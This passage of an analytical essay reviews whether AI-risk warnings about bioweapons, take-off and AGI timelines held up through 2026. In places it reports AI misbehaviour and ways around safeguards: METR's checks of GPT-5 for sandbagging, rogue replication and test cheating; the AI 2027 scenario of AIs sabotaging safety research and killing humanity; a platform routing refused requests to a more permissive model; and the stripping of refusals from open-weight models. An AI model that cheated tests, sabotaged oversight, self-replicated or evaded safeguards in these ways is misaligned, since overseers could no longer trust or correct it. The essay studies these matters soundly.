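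The question of motive is harder to dismiss. Amodei asked Congress to make new models pass strict tests before release, and established companies can meet such rules more easily than newcomers. Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that in September 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic published a long account of how people had misused its models. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), asked whether that month's wider alarm about AI was a ploy to raise valuations, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle. Many scientists think existing precautions against AI-designed weapons are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*.

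Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is less sensational than its timing suggests. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that might support either medicine or weapons. The company wrote that it was not claiming the scientists intended harm, and that it did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It also volunteered that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, which counts against the idea that it was trying to frighten people.

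Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, went further than Anthropic did. In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research. The people involved were trained scientists, mostly with institutions behind them, so their conduct is a reason for concern about governments but has little bearing on Amodei's prediction that AI would widen the range of people able to mount an attack.

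The better reply to the charge of self-interest is that the most important evidence doesn't come from Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, helped fund the laboratory trial, but the researchers published a result that weakened the industry's warnings. The reply is weaker for the models of 2026, because so much depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own product. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments. Until it does, critics have good reason to discount what it says about CB-2.

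### Guardrails and models anyone can download

Amodei's defenders can say that the danger he described didn't arrive because developers put guardrails in place. To support this, they need evidence that there was something to prevent. The evidence is against them for the models of mid-2025. The novices in the laboratory used models with the classifiers switched off and still got little help, so the classifiers can't be the reason 2025 was quiet. The defence might be right for the models of mid-2026, but it would take a similar trial with the classifiers off to show it. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues described such a trial as still to be done.

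It is also doubtful that the guardrails were "appropriate", to use Amodei's word. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Anthropic's cases from 2026 are more mixed. In one, the classifiers restricted a researcher working on a dangerous flu virus to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, the operators of a platform for scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve set up their software so that requests Claude refused went to a competitor's more permissive model.

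Amodei had pointed out this flaw in relying on any one company's safeguards in 2023. He wrote that even if responsible developers succeeded, bad actors might build their own AI, steal one, or repurpose an open-source model if a powerful enough one became available. People now usually call these downloadable models open-weight. Their users can remove the refusals, no company is monitoring the conversation, and nobody can restore the safeguards.

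Open-weight models are therefore a delayed test of what Amodei said would happen without guardrails. An early result was reassuring. In August 2025, before releasing a downloadable model called gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to be as useful as they could make it for biological misuse. The copy still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High". But OpenAI was testing its own product, and later models were a year or more ahead of it.

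The delay before downloadable models match the best private ones matters more than any single result. If it is about a year, the downloadable models of mid-2026 would be roughly as capable as those in the laboratory trial, which hardly helped novices, so the absence of an attack would be unsurprising. A model as capable as Mythos 5 would be free to download around mid-2027, a year after Amodei's period ended. If Anthropic was right to be unsure about Mythos 5, Claude's filters would by then protect only against people who don't think to use another model.

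### Right about knowledge, early about weapons

Amodei made no failed prediction about harm. Even the spoken version of his warning, which was careless about the condition, gave a date for what AI would enable people to do but no date for an attack.

Whether Amodei was right about capability depends on which end of his two-to-three-year range you use. At two years he was wrong, or at least early. The models of July 2025 had much of the specialist knowledge that he said people couldn't look up, so that part of the forecast came true on time. But the forecast referred to "all the missing pieces," and models that gave beginners the wrong list of materials had not filled them all in. For the same reason, the biological half of Clifford's warning was a false alarm for its stated period of two years, which ended a month earlier.

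After three years, the forecast remains unresolved. The developer of one of the strongest models available in July 2026 was treating it as able to help people with modest training with known biological weapons, but had not shown that it could. Critics can fairly say that there should be clearer evidence by now for a warning given to the Senate as a matter of national security, but they can't fairly call it refuted, because the trial that might refute it used models from a year earlier.

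Researchers could still obtain the missing evidence by repeating the laboratory trial with the models of July 2026, with their filters off and enough participants to detect a doubling. If the novices still failed, Amodei would have been wrong at three years as well as at two. If many of them succeeded, he would have been right about the date, even though the proof came later.

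## GPT-5 and the White House claim that the warnings were wrong

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The timing helped his case because many people had expected GPT-5 to be a big step towards AGI and were disappointed.

### A letdown that scored well

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the expectations himself. According to Obsolete, he said GPT-5 felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject and told a podcast host that it had made him feel "useless relative to the AI".

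OpenAI reported strong test results for GPT-5. The model scored 94.6 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, and 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. When GPT-5 took time to reason, its answers were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. On OpenAI's internal test of work from more than 40 occupations, it matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases.

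Users were also concerned about the launch's many bugs and OpenAI's decision to shut off its older models without warning, which it quickly reversed. Cal Newport reported in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Altman later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the release, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’*.

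Part of the gap between GPT-5's scores and users' experience came from its design, which combined a quick model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. OpenAI ran its tests at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper limit of what a ChatGPT user might get. Users whose questions went to the quick model were therefore not using the system that produced the headline scores.

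People were also comparing GPT-5 with different earlier models. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, GPT-4 scored 126, o3 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. GPT-5 was therefore a three-point improvement for anyone who had been using o3 since April, but a 24-point improvement over GPT-4. That is nearly twice the 13-point gap between GPT-4 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement over GPT-4 in earlier models.

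Newport, a computer scientist, wrote that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because of larger pretraining runs. When that method began to yield less, he wrote, companies turned to post-training, which he compared to souping up a car they had already built. He thought AI might not get much better for a while.

### What Sacks argued

Sacks made a different case. His post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints in full, says that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, for four reasons:

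- The leading models were clustering around similar scores.
- Companies kept leapfrogging one another with new versions.
- Models were specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.
- People still had to set the goals, supply the context, write the prompts and check the output.

In a take-off, each improvement shortens the wait for the next one. Suppose AI's ability doubles in 12 months, then again in six, then in three. If the pattern continues, all the doublings fit within 24 months, because 12 + 6 + 3 + ... never exceeds 24. If ability instead keeps doubling every 12 months, progress is very fast but isn't a take-off, and rivals a few months behind stay a few months behind.

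Sacks argued that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" if one company had achieved a take-off. The argument is sound for August 2025, because rivals could hardly have overtaken a model that was rapidly making itself smarter. It doesn't rule out a later take-off, and Sacks didn't claim that it did. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". People who quote his opening line tend to omit this caveat, much as headline writers omitted Matt Clifford's hedges.

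Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI (not the essayist Rohit Krishnan), was less careful. He called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". One release could show that AGI had not arrived by August 2025, but it could not prove that AGI was not imminent, because "imminent" might mean one year or five.

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted Sacks's post on his blog and agreed with it, although he was "quite pleased with GPT-5". He thought the model counted against the extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian.

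### Which warnings this answers

The White House claim applies to few of the warnings of 2023. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction do not mention one model racing ahead by improving itself. The warnings to which Clifford and Dario Amodei attached dates were about people using AI to build weapons or attack computer networks. Hinton's range of dates does not begin until 2028. Even Yudkowsky, whose article in TIME is closest to what Sacks described, based his case on the difficulty of controlling anything smarter than people, however it became smarter.

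Others had told the take-off story before Sacks, though. El Louadi traces it to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines. Many advocates took it seriously. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* fits Sacks's description much better than anything from 2023. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". But nobody's deadline for a take-off had passed when Sacks wrote.

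Some of what Sacks presented as good news was what the advocates feared. The pause letter complained of an out-of-control race between laboratories, and Sacks was describing a closer race. He welcomed open-source models that offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost. Amodei had told the Senate that someone might repurpose such a model to get around responsible companies' safeguards. Sacks reasonably counted competition as protection because he feared an alliance between one dominant company and the state more than he feared misuse, but for someone worried about biological weapons, the same competition makes things worse.

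### On trend, and judged low-risk

Obsolete reports that 20 interviewees who work in AI safety, including Bengio and Hinton, mostly found the disappointment over GPT-5 "more distracting than illuminating". A good argument for this view is that GPT-5 was about as capable as the earlier pace of progress implied.

The evaluator METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could be dangerous, estimates models' time horizons on software tasks, much as the AI Security Institute does for hacking, and sets the required success rate at 50 percent. Figures quoted in a forum discussion, *tdko's Shortform*, put this time horizon at 92 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. METR's original estimate was that the horizon doubled every seven months. The two releases were 3.7 months apart, so that trend predicts

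92 × 2^(3.7/7) ≈ 133 minutes.

GPT-5 was slightly above that. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR later fitted a faster trend to recent models, with a doubling every 3.5 months. GPT-5 was well below the 190 or so minutes that trend implied. Epoch AI's index gives a similar result. A line through the record-setting reasoning models puts the frontier at 150.1 on GPT-5's release date, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI drew that line a year later and included GPT-5 among the points, so it can't show that anyone had predicted the score, but it does show that GPT-5 was not a sign of a slowdown.

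METR also examined GPT-5 before its release for signs that it could escape human control. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewer read the model's written reasoning to check whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests. METR judged this unlikely, though the reviewer caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist meant to establish that the results weren't misleading.

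When METR assessed a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it restated its conclusion about GPT-5, which was that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through the automation of AI research or through "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running outside anyone's control. The finding covered only those two dangers and relied partly on what OpenAI told METR. Still, it poses a problem for the crying-wolf charge, because an organisation founded to look for this kind of danger inspected the model that critics cite most often and reported that it was probably safe in those respects.

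Sacks could have cited METR to support another of his claims. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR also found that an AI agent's code often passed a task's automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. At that point AI was poorly suited to speeding up its own development.

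### The scholarly version

El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, made the sceptical case at length in a paper dated 30 November 2025. He argued against *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, but did not examine the warnings of 2023. He wrote that after 60 years nobody had seen a machine improve itself in a sustained way, and that people had devised every major technical advance since 2023. Both claims fairly described the public record, and they support what Sacks said about take-off.

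El Louadi's two quantitative arguments are weaker. The first is a chart in which models' prediction errors fall smoothly from 2012 to 2025, without the sudden bend that a take-off would produce. But he calculated the errors labelled as observed from the growth in training computation, using a 2020 formula, instead of measuring them. The line would therefore be smooth however the models actually performed.

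The second is that yearly spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while annual gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But by then models were close to the highest score that MMLU's faulty questions allow, so gains had to shrink. On Epoch AI's index, where models are less likely to reach a maximum score, progress sped up from 6 points a year to 14.

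Sacks saw power spreading among competitors, but El Louadi cites a claim that four firms control 90 percent of computing power, and he thinks talk of extinction distracts people from this concentration. He was more careful than Krishnan about the future, writing that his data to 2025 did not rule out a later acceleration.

### The cluster a year later

Epoch AI's scores make it possible to check Sacks's claims about competition. The table lists each developer's best public model at the time of his post and in mid-August 2026.

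| Developer | August 2025 | Score | August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 146.9 | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.8 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.4 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 142.0 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 |
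| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 140.6 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |

The gap between the first and last of these eight fell from 17 points to about 7, or roughly six months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The lead passed from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, and to Anthropic in June 2026. Sacks was right about clustering and leapfrogging, and his description was more accurate a year later than when he wrote it.

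However, public models may no longer be the best guide to how close the companies are. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, and that the one from November was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November. If companies keep their best models to themselves, one could gain a large lead without outsiders noticing.

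Sacks's claim about specialisation has held up less well. In February 2026 GPT-5.3 Codex, a model named for coding, had the top score on Epoch AI's general index. The AI Security Institute concluded that models' hacking skills were a by-product of general improvements. Epoch AI's study of whether progress had sped up gives Sacks some support, because one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure gives models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Models still improve most at the tasks their developers train them to do, but those tasks now cover a wide range.

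Sacks's claim that models need heavy prompting and constant checking is now largely out of date. Willison thought that the coding models of late 2025 had crossed an invisible line beyond which many harder problems became possible. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives METR's time horizon for one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, as 4 hours 50 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's figure from three and a half months earlier. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened simulated network without human help. People had still chosen the target, so the part of Sacks's claim about setting goals still holds.

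Newport's suggestion that AI might stay about as good as it was has turned out to be wrong. In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. gw, a LessWrong commenter, guesses in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that either GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased model with the same pretraining solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. These results aren't AGI, so anyone who promised AGI by the end of 2026 was too early. But they make the claim "effectively proven wrong" look rash.

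Sacks still held this view in September 2026, when he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

### Has a take-off begun?

Sacks's argument depends most on this claim, which was first seriously challenged in late 2026. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, which came from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. El Louadi had looked for a bend in a calculated curve and found none, but the measured curve bends in February 2026, three months after his paper.

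A take-off would first appear as a bend in the curve, but a bend also has more ordinary explanations. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The earlier part of the curve fits this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Newport was therefore right that pretraining had stalled, at least at OpenAI, but wrong to expect only modest gains from post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest example of larger gains. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

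The bend may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI acknowledged its test sample was small. Mowshowitz doubts that the sample explains the bend.

Public models show little sign of a take-off either. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rose in a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, whereas a take-off should bend it upwards. Anthropic's models did start improving faster in late 2025, which some people attributed to AI helping with AI research. But nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had made a similar jump a year earlier, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, and Anthropic may have reached the same improvement in training later.

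So Sacks's claim that no model had pulled far ahead of the rest was still correct in December 2026, but people inside the industry no longer treated self-improvement as a discredited idea. Kaplan wrote that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because alignment remains so uncertain. OpenAI's chief scientist thought a burst of discoveries in training methods might come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the skills relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

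The next year of loss data should help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, the curve should flatten once the backlog is used up. If AI is speeding up the research, the curve should keep falling at least as fast, and Sacks's test of whether the companies in second and third place can still leapfrog the leader would then matter most.

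## AI 2027 and other attempts to date or hedge a warning

In April 2025, four months before GPT-5 came out, a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the best-known description of the take-off that Sacks thought GPT-5 had disproved. In its scenario, a company builds superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task) by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* had a year in its title, unlike most of the 2023 warnings, which had no date or a loose one. Its authors nevertheless thought superintelligence would probably come later than 2027.

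### The story and the forecast behind it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. His co-author Eli Lifland described the plot in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the scenario, AI starts to speed up AI research noticeably in early 2026. A year later it is close to doing all the programming at the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, and China steals the model. AIs then design successively better AIs and reach superintelligence within about a year. When staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company does not slow down, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it slows down for a few months and people keep control, partly through luck.

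Lifland acknowledged that this much detail makes a forecast less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. He recalled giving only a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the scenario assigns to its AIs. He also thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that AIs with the wrong goals would kill everybody.

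The part of AI 2027 that outsiders can score is in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and with 5 percent of its computing budget the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. Lifland's median was 2030, meaning he thought this 50 percent likely by then, and his 80 percent range ran from 2026 to after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

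Kokotajlo and Lifland define AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They set the story in 2027 because it was close to the mode, the single most likely year. A mode can fall well before a median when the possible dates stretch far into the future. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, then 18 percent in 2027, 15 in 2028, 10 in 2029, 7 in 2030 and smaller amounts in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030, and there is an 82 percent chance that AGI arrives in some other year than 2027.

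There was also a practical reason for the 2027 date. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group started writing, and it moved to 2028 about two months before publication. One of the authors, in a reply quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, said it was by then too late to rewrite the scenario to happen a year later.

### How the dates moved

The authors have publicly revised their estimates several times. The table gives their medians for AGI. Most come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

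| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

The first correction came within five weeks, in May 2025, when Lifland changed the calculations in response to criticism. This moved one model's median for the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 and the other's from 2028 to 2030. A critic who writes as titotal then found further faults. The authors accepted some of these and also found a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, which had made one model's date about nine months too early. A warning that AI "may soon" be dangerous would have had no calculations to check for such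 mistakes.

In December 2025 the group replaced both models. *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates that full automation of coding will come three to five years later than the old models implied. It attributes the change mostly to corrected assumptions and less to developments in AI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. It concerns an easier milestone, the "automated coder". This is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Models' time horizon on coding tasks was doubling about every four months, faster than either had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

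In August 2026 the group added a simpler method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If *U* is the present speed-up, *A* the speed-up at which AI could replace the programmers, and *T* the time in which *U* − 1 doubles, then

waiting time = *T* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo put *U* at 2, *A* at 20 and *T* at 5 months. That gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which points to May 2028. The wait depends heavily on *U*, which nobody has measured well. If *U* is 1.2, meaning programmers are only 1.2 times as fast, the wait is 33 months.

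The AI Futures Project also graded the scenario in August and found that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. AI 2027 had wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and it was also wrong about how many people would name AI as an important issue. Its predictions about the automation of coding were close. FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched a year earlier, wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions now seemed "scarily close" to reality.

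The same August post made the forecasts harder to score in one way. The authors admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and said that from then on they would assume development went as fast as was technically feasible. The condition is reasonable, but they added it sixteen months after publication, and if AGI is late, they and their critics may disagree about whether regulation was the cause. The group had published no later revision by late November 2026.

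### What readers remembered

The scenario reached far more people than its authors had expected, including Vice President JD Vance, and most of them remembered the year. When the authors published their new model, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", with superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that several such articles had compared the mode of its old forecast with the median of its new one, and had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI had moved two to three years later.

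*AI 2027* hedged its date. A footnote on the front page said that its authors' medians were somewhat later than the story, and the announcement, *AI 2027: What Superintelligence Looks Like*, included the sentence "We are highly uncertain, of course". Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's drafts to make them more readable, subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*). But the research page of the scenario's own website says that it "predicts AIs with superhuman coding ability in 2027". Journalists and other readers who took the title as a firm prediction were therefore reading it as its authors had summarised it.

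Critics found the revisions funny. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied "bro what", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, wrote that "timelines keep expanding".

Over a longer period, these timelines had mostly shortened. Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and his median had reached 2027 by the end of 2022. Opinion also shifted well beyond this group. Wiblin (2026) describes short timelines sweeping the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and sentiment reversing in the second half of the year. Anyone who laughed at the forecasters for lengthening their timelines in 2025 should also have noticed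 that they shortened them in 2026.

A good but less common criticism is that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about three years away in April 2025 and still about three years away in April 2026, after a year of very fast progress. One year of this is not a serious problem, but if the median is still about three years away in 2028, the forecast will have become one whose date never arrives.

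Kokotajlo has replied that he and his co-authors always expected people to declare them discredited in 2028. In 2025, one sympathetic reviewer predicted the same backlash and wished the authors had warned of it more prominently than in a footnote. Foreseeing the ridicule shows that they were candid with themselves, but it doesn't excuse the title, because other people with similar fears will lose credibility too. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, worried in late 2025 that if life still looks normal in 2027, people will feel the whole outlook has been disproved, including the views of researchers who never expected AGI so soon. Helen Toner feared a similar loss of credibility.

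If 2027 ends without AGI, people should change their minds only a little. Lifland said in early 2026 that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose a sceptic gives it 2 percent. Kokotajlo then puts about 80 percent on AGI not arriving by then, and the sceptic puts 98 percent on it. If it doesn't arrive, a listener who had trusted the two equally should favour the sceptic by 98 to 80, or about 55 to 45. Krueger fears that the public will side entirely with the sceptics.

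*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same group published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The year is a target, but readers who take it as a forecast, as they did with *AI 2027*, will conclude that the forecast has slipped by thirteen years.

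### Warnings without a year

Yudkowsky and Soares took the opposite approach in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Like the TIME article, the book doesn't say when this would happen, because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the path to it. Their credibility therefore shouldn't depend on whether 2027 is quiet or progress is rapid.

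A probability range is more informative. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 9 percent chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026, and wrote that there was "still 6% that there's no AGI even in 2050". Lifland's 80 percent range for the automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Giving such wide ranges is honest, but they may rule out little.

Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a little under 30 percent for the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, up from about 15 percent. A forecast of 30 percent will score 0.49 if that happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while the older 15 percent would score 0.72 or 0.02. The arrival of AGI is a single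 event, and one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. To build a record before then, forecasters have to give odds on many smaller steps, such as test scores, revenue and hacking skills. *AI 2027* was unusually good in this respect, since its predicted pace of progress could be checked against reality within a year.

A warning that gives a date but no probability has the drawbacks of both dating and hedging. Anthropic has said that it expects AI about as capable as a "country of geniuses" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this to be clearly falsified by the middle of that year, but finds it unclear what probability the company meant, though some of its statements sound like more than 50 percent. If the date passes without such AI, critics will be able to say Anthropic broke a promise, even if the company says it only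 described a possibility.

### If a model can do this, then do that

If-then commitments replace the date with a test. Anthropic published the first prominent set in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. The evaluation group that became METR urged other developers to write their own. A year later Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gave the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations aren't ready, the developer delays the model. In one of his examples, the capability is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, and the mitigations include security strong enough to prevent the model's theft.

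This wording lets people act together without agreeing on a timeline. Someone who thinks no model will ever help a novice build a weapon gives up almost nothing by signing the commitment, since they don't expect anyone to have to carry it out. If the capability never appears, the commitment won't have been a false alarm.

The commitments proved hard to apply because tests seldom gave a clear yes or no. By the time Anthropic put its stronger protections on Claude Opus 4, the condition for acting had in practice become "if we can't show that the model lacks capability X". This is safer, but a company can now apply the protections without anyone learning whether the danger is real.

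The companies could also rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and put more weight on published risk reports and safety goals. It argued that a company that stopped alone would let less careful developers set the pace. That may well be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. An if-then commitment is weak if the company that made it can change it before the condition is met, which is a reason to put such rules into law or contracts between companies.

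### Whether hedges can move politicians

The forum essayist who searched for failed predictions in January 2025 advised advocates to emphasise their uncertainty and present strict policies as protection against a possible catastrophe, not a certain one. The essayist also suggested, with less confidence, making fewer and vaguer forecasts. If dangerous AI might arrive by 2027, advocates could push for policies that would work in that case without arguing about whether it would arrive in 2027 or 2028.

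A reader objected in the comments that politicians don't respond to that kind of language. The reader wrote that in everyday politics, people who want urgent action sound urgent, and that overconfidence hurts their credibility only with technical experts, who matter less than voters and officials. The reader put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90 percent and was willing to be accused of crying wolf if it didn't happen. The essayist accepted that confidence has benefits but thought the risk to credibility outweighed them.

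*AI 2027* gives the objector some support. Vance read it, and in September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its authors had considered the title *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which might have drawn less attention. But attention does not guarantee legislation, and the objector was wrong about who notices a missed date. Officials who dislike a policy have good reason to remember the forecast that came with it. Sacks and Krishnan were both White House advisers when they used GPT-5 and lengthening timelines to argue against the advocates.

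The objector also conflated confidence with urgency. Someone can say urgently that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is intolerable. In another forum discussion, a commenter suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wording is easy to understand and true to the forecasts. The weaker half of the essayist's advice is to make fewer forecasts. Doing so would protect advocates from ridicule, but critics could not have found the errors in *AI 2027* if it had never been published.

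### Clifford's warning with odds attached

Matt Clifford's warning of June 2023 had a date but no odds and no test. With the benefit of hindsight and invented odds, the cyber half could have read:

"There is a 30 percent chance by 5 June 2025, and a 60 percent chance by 5 June 2026, that at least once in ten attempts an AI model with its safeguards off will break into a simulated industrial network without human help and reach the computers that control its machinery. If a model does this, its developer should keep it from the public until outside testers have found that its safeguards work."

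The forecast's first date would have passed without a success, according to the AI Security Institute's results. The second would have been correct, because a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, the simulation with industrial controls, in May 2026. The table compares this invented forecast with two more confident ones, which are also invented.

| Forecaster | Odds for June 2025 | Odds for June 2026 | Average Brier score |
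|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten warning | 30% | 60% | 0.125 |
| Confident sceptic | 2% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Confident alarmist | 90% | 95% | 0.41 |

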